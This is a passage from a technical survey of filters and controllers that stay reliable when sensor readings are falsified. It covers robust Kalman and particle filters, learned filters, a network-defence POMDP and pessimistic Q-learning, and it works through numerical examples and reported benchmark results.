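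Yang and Boyd allow for large errors in both the prediction and the measurement by putting a Huber penalty on each. The two thresholds then determine whether the filter attributes a large innovation mainly to the prediction or to the measurement. With a threshold of 1 for the prediction and 2 for the measurement, an innovation of 10 moves the best-fitting estimate by 9. With the thresholds swapped, the estimate moves by 1. In the first case the shift has no upper limit as the innovation grows, so the exact solution no longer protects against a false measurement. Yang and Boyd's filter usually takes only two steps towards the solution, which would limit the shift to 1.5 here.

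In a test on a simulated vehicle, one force in ten had ten times the usual variance, and one measurement in ten had a hundred times the usual variance. The typical error was 4.55 for the Kalman filter, 3.50 for WoLF and 3.19 for the new filter. Without outliers, the new filter's error was about 7 per cent higher than the Kalman filter's, at 1.50 compared with 1.40. In a simulated chain of chemical reactors, the new filter reduced the error by more when there were outliers, but increased it by about 15 per cent when there were none. The outliers were random and equally likely in every direction, so these results are little guide to how the filter would perform against an attacker who pushes in the same direction every time.

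### A guarantee when the attacker cannot choose the moment

In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Sitan Chen, Frederic Koehler, Ankur Moitra and Morris Yau assume that each time step is corrupted independently with probability η, which must be less than one half. An attacker who knows the whole true trajectory can replace the measurements at the corrupted steps with any values, and can coordinate those values across steps. The attacker doesn't choose which steps are corrupted, and the filter doesn't know which ones they are.

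No filter can recover the true state exactly even from honest noisy data. The benchmark is therefore a Kalman estimator that somehow knows which measurements are false and ignores them. The loss adds the squared mismatch with the honest measurements, in units of measurement variance, to the squared process noise that the estimated path requires, in units of process variance, and averages the sum over time. For T steps, the proposed estimator's loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most

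C · η · log(1/η) · (p + d · (σw²/σv²) · log log T),

plus a term that vanishes as T grows. Here p and d are the numbers of components in the measurement and the state, σw² and σv² are the variances of the process and measurement noise, and C depends on the system. The factor log log T is only about 2.6 after a million steps. An ordinary Kalman filter has no such bound, since one false value can make its loss as large as the attacker likes.

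The method judges the measurements together. It looks for a path that obeys the dynamics and fits all but roughly a fraction η of the measurements, and it requires the retained measurements in every stretch of time to carry enough information about the state. A later measurement can therefore lead the method to keep an earlier one that looked wrong when it arrived, whereas an ordinary gate accepts or rejects each measurement only once. This version needs the whole record, so for real-time use Chen and colleagues run the estimator on all the data so far, discard measurements that fall outside its confidence band, and give the rest to an ordinary Kalman filter. The method runs in polynomial time but needs far more computation than a Kalman update, and the bound contains log T instead of log log T.

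The guarantee fails if the attacker can choose which time steps to corrupt. Chen and colleagues show this with a random walk. Near the end of the record, the attacker invents a second random walk that starts from the true state. At a random half of the remaining steps, the attacker replaces the true measurement with a noisy measurement of the invented walk. Half of the measurements from these remaining steps fit each path, and both are equally plausible under the dynamics, so no algorithm can determine which is real.

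For example, suppose both noise variances are 1 and an attacker can corrupt 5 per cent of the measurements in a record of 1,000 steps. If the attacker concentrates all 50 corruptions in the last 100 steps, any estimator will have a mean squared error of at least about 12.6 over those steps. A Kalman filter with uncorrupted measurements would have an error of about 0.6.

The timing of an attack also matters when a sensor measures different parts of the state in turn. If each of ten components is measured only at every tenth step, an attacker who can choose which one step in ten to corrupt can hide a component permanently. Random corruption at the same rate would leave most measurements of each component intact.

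The guarantee also requires that the unmanipulated measurements be enough to determine the state, and that the system's own dynamics not make errors grow without limit. If errors do grow this way, the filter can diverge when too many measurements are false, even if the false ones have been identified.

Chen and colleagues let an attacker change a reading by any amount but assume that most readings are unaltered, so their theorem doesn't cover an attacker who alters every reading slightly.

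### Cameras and other nonlinear sensors

Few robots have linear dynamics and linear sensors. An extended Kalman filter predicts with a nonlinear transition function f and measurement function h, and computes the gain from their slopes at the current estimate. The gain still doesn't depend on the size of the new innovation, and Duran-Martin and colleagues' proof that a measurement can have unlimited influence also covers this filter.

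A false measurement can now also distort later gains, because the filter calculates the slopes at the wrong estimate. Suppose a camera measures an obstacle's width as 1,000/s pixels at a distance of s metres. An attack has moved the estimate to 40 m, while the true distance is 20 m. The filter predicts a width of 25 pixels, but the next unaltered image shows 50. At 40 m the slope is −0.625 pixels per metre, so a filter that relied entirely on the image would subtract 40 m from its estimate and place the obstacle at 0 m.

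Many systems use a neural network to turn an image into a position, which the filter treats as a measurement. A designer can estimate Σv from the network's errors on ordinary images, but errors under attack follow a different pattern. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) notes that attacked detections no longer have Gaussian errors and can destabilise the standard filter. Its modified filter combines the detections with motion estimates from a camera and inertial sensors. It treats a detection suppressed by the attack as a missing measurement. Among the reported positions, it uses the one closest to the prediction, taking uncertainty into account as a gate does.

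A single larger Σv may not be enough either. In simulations for *GUARDIAN* (2026), an attacker shifted a vehicle's estimated position towards the centre of a circle, so the real vehicle drifted outwards towards the unsafe region. The size of the estimation error depended on the vehicle's position and the arrangement of the landmarks it used. A standard safety filter, which overrides actions that could lead to danger, did not keep every run safe, but a version that accounted for how vulnerable each state was did.

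### Passing the estimate to a policy

The simplest way to join a Kalman filter to a learned policy is to feed the policy the mean m in place of the true state. This is optimal when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, but that guarantee does not cover a neural policy with a crash penalty. Suppose the estimated distance is 28 m and the vehicle, as before, needs 25 m to stop. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the probability that the vehicle must already brake is about 0.1 per cent, well below the earlier threshold of 1 per cent. If it is 2 m, the probability is 6.7 per cent, and the vehicle should brake. The mean is the same in both cases, so the policy needs the covariance too.

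Feeding the mean to the policy also relies on the filter's errors being similar to those in training. A policy trained on smooth estimates may behave unpredictably when a gate finally accepts a reading and the estimate jumps by 9.4 m.

The filter also weakens erratic attacks more than steady ones. In the scalar example, a false offset that changes sign at every reading shrinks to a third of its size in the estimate. A constant offset shifts the estimate by half its size after one reading and by almost its full size after five. The policy therefore still has to cope with the whole attack budget if the attacker holds the offset constant for several readings.

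### Learned gains

KalmanNet keeps the predict and correct steps but uses a recurrent neural network (a network with memory) to compute the gain. Its inputs include innovations and recent changes in the measurements, so the gain can depend on the sensor's readings. Such a network could learn to discount implausible readings if its training data contained them. But an attacker could search for readings that produce a harmful gain, and no theorem like the one for WoLF limits their effect.

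*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that designers train the network on the error of the final estimate, without giving it a target gain. The basic version also doesn't compute a covariance, so the chi-squared gate lacks the S it needs, and the policy has no measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) add a learned covariance in *Recursive KalmanNet* and report better accuracy than the Kalman filter and KalmanNet under non-Gaussian measurement noise. A French-language study of the same filter, also titled *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), found that its accuracy stayed close to that of the optimal filter when the measurement noise differed between training and testing. However, the learned covariances did not always match the actual errors, so a gate or cautious policy that relied on them could be wrong even without an attack.

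Larger changes are harder for these filters. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that monitors KalmanNet's innovations and triggers retraining during operation when the filter seems to have become unreliable. Retraining doesn't require the true states, because it adjusts the filter to predict incoming measurements better. This improved tracking when noise levels or model parameters changed, including on a recorded robot journey with altered measurement noise. Under an observation attack, retraining could be harmful because the filter would learn to predict the attacker's measurements.

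## How does a particle filter weigh states and actions?

A Gaussian belief has a single peak, so it describes some kinds of uncertainty badly. A robot in a building with two identical floors may know exactly where it is along the corridor but not which floor it is on. The mean of its belief then lies between the floors, where the robot cannot be. A particle filter represents the belief by a set of guesses at the true state, called particles, with weights that sum to 1. Some particles can be on one floor and some on the other. The transition model T and the observation model Z can take almost any form, as long as a computer can draw next states from T and evaluate Z.

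### Where the weights come from

Importance sampling uses weights to estimate averages under one distribution, the target, from samples drawn from another, the proposal. Each sample's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose a road is clear with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1, but the program draws "clear" and "blocked" equally often. It can correct for this by giving each "clear" sample a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each "blocked" sample a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The correction works only if the proposal can produce every state that the target allows.

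In a particle filter, the target is the probability of a whole path of states, given all the readings so far. When a path grows by one step from s to s′, the model multiplies its probability by T(s′|s,a)·Z(o|s′), apart from a constant that is the same for every path. The program draws s′ from a proposal g(s′|s,a,o), so the probability of drawing the path gains the factor g. Dividing one by the other gives the weight update for particle i:

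wᵢ′ ∝ wᵢ · Z(o|sᵢ′) · T(sᵢ′|sᵢ,a) / g(sᵢ′|sᵢ,a,o).

This is sequential importance sampling. The simplest choice of proposal is T itself, which gives the original 1993 version, known as the bootstrap filter. T then cancels, leaving

wᵢ′ ∝ wᵢ · Z(o|sᵢ′).

The bootstrap filter moves each particle at random according to T, multiplies its weight by the likelihood of the reading, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. These are the predict and correct steps of the exact update, with a sum over particles instead of a sum over all states.

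Before rescaling, the weights add up to Σᵢ wᵢ Z(o|sᵢ′). This sum estimates the probability of the new reading given the earlier ones, which is P(o|b,a) in the exact update. The filter in *Particle Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025) computes this quantity at every step. As in the exact update, rescaling removes it from the belief, here by dividing each weight by the sum.

### Degeneracy and resampling

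The filter multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of each new reading, so small differences compound. If each reading is twice as likely in one particle's state as in another's, ten readings turn equal weights into a ratio of 1,024 to 1. Eventually one particle has almost all the weight, which is called particle degeneracy, and the computer spends its time moving particles that contribute almost nothing.

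The usual measure of how evenly the weight is spread across particles is the effective sample size, 1/Σᵢ wᵢ², which *vSMC* (2013) credits to Liu and Chen (1998). It ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when all N particles have equal weight.

A particle filter corrects uneven weights by resampling. It draws N new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probabilities equal to their weights, then resets every weight to 1/N. Particles with large weights are copied several times, and most of the others disappear. Resampling adds random error, so *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes filters that resample only when the weights have become too uneven. A common rule, which *Incorporating the ChEES Criterion into Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) follows, is to resample when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles.

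The number of copies a particle leaves also depends on how the particles are drawn. With ten independent draws, a particle of weight 0.3 leaves three copies on average, but often two or four. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end along a line and picks the particles at ten evenly spaced points, which gives exactly three copies. *Particle Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* reports that systematic resampling works better in practice.

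Resampling can only copy states that some particle already occupies. Tan and Xu give the example of an item hidden in one of K places, with a sensor that is never wrong. The probability that none of the filter's N random initial particles is in the right place is (1−1/K)^N, which is 37 per cent for 100 places and 100 particles.

### Four particles and a reading of 10

Suppose a filter has four particles, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, with equal weights. The sensor measures position with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and it reports 10. The reading is 7 standard deviations from the nearest particle and 10 from the farthest, so something is probably wrong with either the reading or the particles.

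The likelihoods are proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the particle to the reading. The likelihood of the particle at 2 is about 1,800 times smaller than that of the particle at 3, and those of the other two are far smaller still. After rescaling, the particle at 3 has 99.94 per cent of the weight, and the effective sample size is 1.00.

A more plausible reading of 3 would have given the particle at 3 only 57 per cent of the weight. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood of a reading o is exp(o − 2.5) times as high at 3 as at 2, and this ratio grows without limit as o increases. A reading far above all the particles is therefore less plausible, but it gives the nearest particle a larger share of the weight.

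The weights therefore rank the states against one another but don't measure how far to trust the reading. That information is in their sum before rescaling. The average likelihood over the four particles is 0.17 for a reading of 3 and about 2 × 10⁻¹² for a reading of 10. A filter that checks this average against a threshold can reject the second reading, as a gate would.

The effective sample size cannot replace this check, because it can be higher after an implausible reading than after a plausible one. Suppose the noise follows a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, which has very heavy tails, so that the likelihoods are proportional to 1/(1+d²). After an implausible reading of 10, the four weights are 0.17, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35, and the effective sample size is 3.7. After a plausible reading of 3, it is only 2.5.

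Resampling can make the damage permanent. Suppose the true position is 0 and never changes. In the Gaussian example, four independent draws have a 99.8 per cent chance of producing four copies of the particle at 3. The copies have equal weights, so the effective sample size returns to 4 even though only one distinct state is left. If T includes no random movement, no later reading can restore the other positions.

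An exact filter over the same four positions would recover. Its most probable position would be the one closest to the average of all the readings. After 20 correct readings of 0, that average would be 10/21, or 0.48, so position 0 would be the most probable again. Random movement in T gives a particle filter some chance of recovery too, but particles must move back to the true state before the readings can increase its weight.

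### Likelihoods that limit one reading's influence

Boustati, Damoulas and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Bayesian Filtering via Sequential Monte Carlo*, address the problem by replacing the likelihood while leaving the rest of the particle filter unchanged. Their starting point is that Bayes' rule is one case of a more general update, in which each state's probability is multiplied by exp(−loss) and the loss measures how badly the state fits the reading. Using −ln Z(o|s) as the loss gives Bayes' rule. That loss has no upper limit, because it grows indefinitely as Z approaches zero. They substitute a loss from a measure called the β-divergence, which gives the generalised likelihood

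G(o|s) = exp( Z(o|s)^β / β − (1/(β+1)) ∫ Z(x|s)^(β+1) dx ).

The integral over all possible readings x is the same for every state when the sensor's noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, so it cancels. If Z(o|s) is extremely small in every state, the first term is close to zero everywhere, G is almost constant, and the reading has almost no effect. With a noise standard deviation of 1, one reading can change the odds between two states by a factor of at most about 9,200 when β = 0.1 and 64 when β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, the update approaches Bayes' rule.

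Tempering is a simpler idea that raises Z to a power between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, this is the same as assuming a larger variance. Boustati and colleagues point out that their method behaves differently from inflating the variance, and the four-particle example shows how. The table gives the weight of the particle at 3 after one reading. The last row adds an attack component to the Gaussian, as in the exact filter, with ρ = 0.01 and false readings spread evenly over a range of 100 units.

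| Likelihood | Reading 3 | Reading 5.5 | Reading 10 | Reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.57 | 0.95 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Gaussian to the power 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.57 | over 0.999 |
| Cauchy | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| β-divergence, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian with attack component | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Tempering reduces the effect of ordinary readings, but a sufficiently extreme reading can still dominate the weights. The last three likelihoods use ordinary readings almost fully and ignore extreme ones, leaving the particle at its starting weight of 0.25. However, an attacker can choose a reading of 5.5, which puts 94 per cent of the weight on one particle in the filter with the attack component, even though that filter completely ignores a reading of 10. The Cauchy likelihood is the least affected of the three at 5.5, because an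 error of 2.5 is already fairly ordinary under it.

Boustati and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated moving object. On average, one measurement in ten had an error with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1. Over a wide range of β, their filter's typical squared error was about a tenth of the ordinary particle filter's and a hundredth of the Kalman filter's. It was close to that of a filter given the true mixture of good and bad measurements. This is encouraging for a designer who doesn't know how the readings will go wrong, although someone still has to choose β. Boustati and colleagues choose the value that gives the best predictions of measurements in earlier data, judged by median error so that outliers don't dominate.

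In a second simulation, an aircraft estimated its position from its height above mapped terrain. Some measurements contained extra noise from a Cauchy distribution (a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom). When these measurements were rare, the new filter outperformed one that used the Cauchy distribution as its likelihood, because that heavy-tailed likelihood was wrong for most of the data. The gap narrowed as contaminated measurements became more common. The ordinary filter's effective sample size dropped sharply at the largest outliers and its estimated uncertainty collapsed, while the new filter avoided both problems.

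Another test used data from a London air-pollution sensor, with the median of the wider sensor network as an approximation of the truth. The new method roughly halved the ordinary particle method's error, from 0.116 to 0.061. Both methods were overconfident: intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of the values contained 65 per cent with the ordinary method and 76 per cent with the new one.

The simulated errors were random, as in Yang and Boyd's tests, but an attacker could repeat a moderate error in one direction. With β = 0.1, two consecutive readings of 5.5 raise the weight of the particle at 3 from 0.82 to 0.97.

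Using more particles would not correct for false readings. Boustati and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sequence of readings, the error of the particle approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. The approximation converges to the belief that the model derives from those readings, so if the readings are false, adding particles brings the filter closer to the wrong belief.

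### Particle filters with learned parts

The filters described so far need a designer to write down T and Z. For a camera, Z would have to give the probability of every possible image in every state, which nobody can write by hand. Several methods instead train neural networks to serve as T and Z.

*Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced PF-RNN. An ordinary recurrent network keeps one memory vector, while PF-RNN keeps a set of weighted vectors and treats each one as a particle. Training determines how the network uses the numbers in a vector, so they have no fixed meaning such as "distance". One learned function updates each vector and adds random noise of a learned size. Another uses the new input and a vector to compute the factor that multiplies the vector's weight. The network then makes its prediction from the weighted average of the vectors.

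Networks learn by gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the result. Ordinary resampling is an obstacle to training because choosing whole particles at random gives no gradient with respect to their weights. PF-RNN instead uses soft resampling, which draws particle i with probability αwᵢ + (1−α)/N and gives the copy a weight proportional to wᵢ divided by that probability. Ma and colleagues use α = 0.5.

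Soft resampling would also have preserved some evidence in the four-particle example. After the reading of 10, the particle at 0 has about a 0.125 probability of being selected at each draw, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one copy survives. The copy keeps a tiny weight, but correct readings could raise it later. But an attacker who knows the network can also use the gradients that make training possible, and attacks such as PGD need them.

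In a test on symmetric mazes, a simulated robot had to work out its position from noisy distances to landmarks. PF-RNNs with 30 particles had smaller errors than ordinary recurrent networks with about as many parameters, and the advantage grew with maze size. In one run, the particles first converged on a wrong, distant position, then spread out again and found the right one. Ma and colleagues remark that a standard particle filter would rarely recover in this way. PF-RNN can because its learned vectors don't have to follow the robot's motion. The ambiguity in this test came from the maze's symmetry, not from manipulated sensors, but other researchers have since used PF-RNN in a defence against observation attacks.

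Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations*, trained this kind of filter jointly with a policy for reward. In their filter, the current reading also influences how the particles move, so more of them end up in states that fit it. The weight update replaces Z(o|s) with a learned compatibility function f(o,s), which, unlike Z, need not sum to 1 over all possible readings for a fixed state.

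This makes f much easier to learn. Multiplying f by any factor that depends only on the reading leaves the belief unchanged, because the factor cancels when the weights are rescaled. Training therefore doesn't teach the network how plausible a reading is overall. In an ordinary particle filter, a designer can use the sum of the weights before rescaling as an alarm. With a learned f, that sum doesn't measure how plausible the reading is, so a designer who wants an alarm needs a separate model of normal readings.

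The policy receives the weighted average of the particles and extra features of the form Σᵢ wᵢ exp(v·sᵢ), with learned vectors v. These features can distinguish sets of particles that have the same average. For example, two equally weighted particles at −1 and +1 have the same average as two particles at 0, but with v = 1 the extra feature is 1.54 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

The main tests used Atari games in which each frame went blank with probability 0.5, in some cases with random video as the background. In Pong with the video background, the method scored 15.7 on average, close to its 15.4 without the video. An ordinary recurrent policy scored 2.6. DVRL, an earlier particle method that learns to model whole images, fell from 18.2 without the video to −19.8 with it. Removing parts of the new method showed what the policy needed:

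| Version, playing Pong with blank frames and a video background | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete method, 15 particles | 15.7 |
| Recurrent network summarises the particles for the policy | 13.1 |
| Policy receives only the average particle | −5.5 |
| One particle | −18.6 |
| Learned model of whole images instead of f | −20.2 |

The average-only version's three training runs had a wide spread of 14 points. Pong also favoured the complete method, as the version with one particle scored higher on several other games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Double Dunk. In a navigation task with images of real buildings, the complete method reached the goal in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 74 per cent for the recurrent policy and 11 per cent for DVRL. These results show that the filter can cope with the kinds of missing frames and irrelevant scenery included in its training, but an attacker would change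 the parts of the image that f relies on.

*DualSMC* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) keeps particles in the real state space, so a person can read the belief directly. It needs the true states during training but not afterwards. One network moves the particles, a second weights them, and a third, the proposer, uses the current reading to suggest new ones. The second network learns to distinguish the true state from the particles, while the proposer learns to suggest states that the second network can't tell from the true one. Wang and colleagues call this an adversarial particle filter, but the adversary is part of the filter and nobody falsifies the readings.

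A proposer can help a filter recover after losing the true state, because it doesn't depend on the old particles, but it also gives a false reading a second way to mislead the filter. Sequential importance sampling corrects for a proposal that favours certain states by dividing the weight by the proposal density g. DualSMC omits this correction and gives the new particles the same weight as the resampled ones. A falsified image can therefore place particles in the wrong area and then raise their weights.

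For planning, DualSMC passes the few particles with the largest weights, together with the average of all the particles, to a policy network that proposes several courses of action. It simulates each course from each of these particles and favours the courses with the best weighted results. Like QMDP, the simulation ignores what future readings would reveal. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of using the same filter in a building with two floors. The robot's sensors gave the same readings on both floors except near the ends, and its goal depended on the floor:

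| What the planner uses | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particle with the largest weight | 95.0% | 73.3 |
| Three particles, with a separate plan for each | 82.7% | 86.9 |
| Three particles and the average, in one plan | 99.4% | 26.9 |

With the last planner, the robot learned to make a short detour that revealed which floor it was on. The planner's simulation does not reward gaining information, but the policy network also learned from the rewards that followed such detours. Planning separately for each particle cannot produce this behaviour, because the planner treats each plan's starting state as certain.

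### Averaging action values over particles

The simplest way to choose an action from particles is to average each action's value over the weighted particles and take the action with the highest average. If a network supplies Q(s,a), the value of action a is Σᵢ wᵢ Q(sᵢ,a). This is the QMDP rule with particles in place of the full belief. In the four-particle example, suppose moving forward is worth 1 from position 3 and −5 from anywhere else, while waiting is always worth 0. After the reading of 10, moving forward has a value of almost 1 under the Gaussian weights, so the controller moves. Under the Cauchy weights the value is −2.9, so it waits. With the attack component, the controller also waits after a reading of 10, but after a reading of 5.5 moving forward has a value of 0.62, so it moves.

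Tan and Xu build a complete learning system around this average and call it PF-MCTQ. The system estimates T and Z from its own experience and updates the estimates at intervals that double in length. A bootstrap filter tracks the belief and resamples at every step. The planner simulates sequences of actions and readings d steps ahead. At the end of each sequence, it averages each action's value over the simulated particles and takes the highest average. It then works backwards from these averages to calculate a value for each action available now.

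Their theorem limits the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy. The bound has four terms:

- **Estimation.** The learned T and Z differ from the true ones, and the system must sometimes explore. After n steps, the total loss from this grows roughly as n^(3/4), so the loss per step tends to zero.
- **Particles.** A finite set of N particles only approximates the belief. This loss per step shrinks as N^(−1/(2κ)), where κ is at least 1 and grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest likelihoods.
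- **Simulation.** The planner runs a limited number of simulations. This loss per step shrinks with the square root of that number, but the constant in front can grow rapidly with d.
- **Structure.** This is the QMDP error discussed earlier, which shrinks as γ^(d+1).

The second term can greatly overstate the error. Tan and Xu's version of the Tiger problem has likelihoods between 0.15 and 0.85 and a discount factor of 0.8, which makes κ about 18.7. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving this term would take more than a hundred billion times as many particles. The measured error fell much faster, from 0.144 with 8 particles to 0.012 with 512. Tan and Xu needed 64 particles, 64 simulations per action and a depth of 9 to bring the particle, simulation and structural errors each below 0.05.

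In the experiments with neural networks, Tan and Xu tested only the average, with d = 0. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, with either the positions or the velocities hidden, the system learned a good policy within a few thousand steps, but the policy collapsed when they ran it for longer. Late in training, a corrected version that updated the policy less often averaged 893 points with positions hidden and 822 with velocities hidden, compared with −396 and −518 for the original. These averages come from only three training runs, and Tan and Xu say the task satisfies none of the theorem's four main assumptions. On HeartSteps, a simulated health-intervention task, the system usually improved on the baseline but did worse than a method tailored to that task.

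The guarantee assumes that every reading comes from one fixed observation model Z that depends only on the current state, and an observation attack breaks that assumption. The attacker need not send readings that are unlikely under the model. In the Tiger problem, if an attacker always reports the wrong door, each reading favours that door by 0.85 to 0.15. Three such readings turn even odds into 182 to 1, ignoring the small chance that the tiger's position changes. The belief becomes almost certain and wrong, even though the likelihoods stay within their assumed limits and the tiger's behaviour still follows T. Extra particles, simulations and depth would only help the system act optimally on that belief.

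If the attack happens while the system is learning, the estimated Z will include the attack's effects, which could help until the attacker changes the rule.

### A particle filter for network defence

A belief can work well when an opponent's behaviour is fixed and the model includes it. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) gives an example from computer security. CAGE-2 is a simulated network of 11 machines in three groups. An intruder works towards a target server, while a defender sees only the alerts of an imperfect detection system. The defender can inspect a machine, install a decoy service, remove malware or restore the machine to a safe state. The defender has to infer what the intruder has done, but this is not an observation attack, because the intruder changes the network itself and doesn't falsify the alerts.

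The network has about 10³⁹ possible states, far too many to compute an exact belief. Le and Stadler's method, BF-PPO, instead uses a particle filter without weights. It picks an old particle at random, simulates one step from it, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated alerts exactly match the real alerts o, repeating this until it has enough particles. It keeps a simulated state s′ with probability Z(o|s′), so the kept particles follow the same distribution that weighting and resampling approximate.

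The number of attempts indicates how improbable a reading is, which the weights do not preserve. On average, the filter needs 1/P(o|b,a) attempts for each particle it keeps. A one-in-a-million reading would take about a million attempts per particle, and a reading that the model considers impossible would keep the filter running forever. A designer could therefore use a long search as an alarm, but would have to decide what the controller does in the meantime.

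BF-PPO then picks one particle at random and gives it to the policy, a neural network trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. This keeps the network small, but a single particle cannot show how uncertain the belief is. If 30 per cent of the particles contain an intruder on a certain server, the policy receives a state with an intruder there 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise it receives a state without one, as it would if the server were certainly safe.

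Le and Stadler compared BF-PPO with the published scores of CARDIFF, the highest-ranked method on the CAGE-2 leaderboard. One type of intruder knows the network and goes straight for the target, while the other explores and tries to take over each machine it meets. Scores are negative because they count damage and costs, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Intruder and length of episode | CARDIFF | BF-PPO |
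|---|---|---|
| Direct, 30 steps | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| Direct, 50 steps | −6.41 | −6.24 |
| Direct, 100 steps | −13.76 | −12.82 |
| Exploring, 30 steps | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| Exploring, 50 steps | −8.69 | −6.92 |
| Exploring, 100 steps | −16.60 | −11.56 |

Each score is an average over 100 episodes. The differences for the direct intruder are small compared with the variation between episodes, but BF-PPO has a clear advantage against the exploring intruder. BF-PPO also needed fewer training episodes.

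Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each intruder, and the filter's simulator contained that intruder's fixed strategy. The scores therefore don't show how BF-PPO would perform against an intruder who adapted to it. Le and Stadler suggest computing the best intruder strategy against a fixed defender, and eventually treating the contest as a game in which both sides can change their strategies.

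## What is gained by acting on the worst state the history allows?

The filters described so far need a probability for every reading, and a designer rarely knows how likely each false reading is. A limit on the size of the falsification is easier to assume. If the attacker can shift a reading by at most ε, the controller can work out which states are still possible and take the action with the best worst-case result among them. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built a defence on this idea. (They are Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, not the Sun and Zheng who developed PA-AD.)

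### A set instead of a distribution

Let B(o) be the states within distance ε of a reading o, and let M be the set of states that are still possible. The controller starts with M = B(o) for the first reading. After each action a and new reading o, it computes

M′ = {s′ : T(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in M}

and then replaces M with M′ ∩ B(o).

The first step keeps every state that the action could have led to, and the second removes those more than ε from the new reading. If ε and T are right, M always contains the true state, because that state was reachable and lies within ε of the reading. This holds however the attacker picks the readings.

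For example, an agent on a six-by-six grid tries to move one column to the right at each step, but sometimes stays where it is. The attacker can shift the reported column and row by at most one each. Positions are given as (column, row), with rows counted from the bottom.

| True position | Reading | Possible before the reading | Possible after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (3, 3) | All 36 cells | Columns 2–4, rows 2–4 (9 cells) |
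| (3, 2) | (2, 2) | Columns 2–5, rows 2–4 (12 cells) | Columns 2–3, rows 2–3 (4 cells) |
| (4, 2) | (5, 1) | Columns 2–4, rows 2–3 (6 cells) | Column 4, row 2 (1 cell) |

Three false readings revealed the exact position because the attacker changed the error each time. If the attacker had shifted every reading one column to the right and one row up, the readings would have been (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 3), and nine cells would have remained possible after each. A constant error therefore defeats this use of history, as it defeats a Kalman filter. The set still contains the true position, though, whereas the Kalman filter assigns high confidence to a wrong one.

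A set of possible states doesn't record how likely each one is, so evidence that makes a state unlikely without ruling it out has no effect. In the Tiger problem, each reading indicates the correct door with probability 0.85, so both doors remain possible after any number of readings. Gaussian noise causes the same problem because it allows every reading in every state. The method therefore suits errors with a hard limit. Its advantage is that it needs no guess about which false readings the attacker prefers. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) makes such a guess by giving more weight to the states in which the reading would be an effective attack.

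### The pessimistic action

The controller picks

argmaxₐ min Q(s,a), with the minimum over all s in M.

It takes the minimum separately for each action, so the worst state for one action may differ from the worst state for another.

Suppose the attacker on the grid has kept the error constant, so that the agent could be anywhere in columns 4–6 and rows 2–4. There is a trap at (5, 5). Moving up is worth −50 from the cell just below the trap and 10 from the other eight possible cells, while waiting is always worth 0. The pessimistic controller waits. A controller that gave each cell equal probability would value moving up at (8 × 10 − 50)/9, or about 3.3, and would move. The agent is actually at (4, 2), where moving up is safe, but the pessimistic controller will wait forever if the error stays constant.

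Acting on the worst possible state protects the vehicle from the attack that added 6 m to every reading. Suppose the controller knows the vehicle's speed and assumes ε = 6 m. When the true distance is d, the reading is d + 6, and the possible distances run from d to d + 12. The vehicle needs 25 m to stop and travels 2 m between readings, so the controller brakes once the shortest possible distance falls below 27 m. Here the shortest possible distance is the true distance, so the vehicle stops in time.

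Acting on the worst state makes the vehicle brake early even when no one has manipulated the readings. If the true distance is d, the shortest possible distance is then d − 6, so the vehicle brakes about 6 m early. If an attacker subtracts 6 m from every reading, the shortest possible distance is d − 12, and the vehicle brakes 12 m early. An attacker who can change each reading by at most 6 m can't make this controller crash, but can still make it stop too soon.

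### Learning the action values

Sun and Zheng use the pessimistic rule both during and after training. The training program has access to the true states, so the network can learn Q(s,a) for them. At each step, a simulated attacker looks for the false reading within ε that would lead to the most harmful action. The controller then chooses its action from the set M.

Sun and Zheng compare this with SA-DQN, a deep Q-network trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in action, and WocaR-DQN, which adds an estimate of the worst-case reward. Both choose actions based on true states during training but on falsified ones afterwards, and Sun and Zheng attribute some of the two methods' failures to this mismatch.

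The neural version is more pessimistic than the basic algorithm. In the basic algorithm, the controller chooses its action pessimistically, but the update uses that action's value in the true next state. The neural version trains the network towards

R + γ maxₐ min Q(m,a), with the minimum over all m in M.

This target uses the value in the worst possible state, even though the program has access to the true one. If the true state is in M, the target can't be higher than the basic algorithm's and will often be lower. The network therefore learns values as if the worst case kept happening, and the caution can accumulate from step to step.

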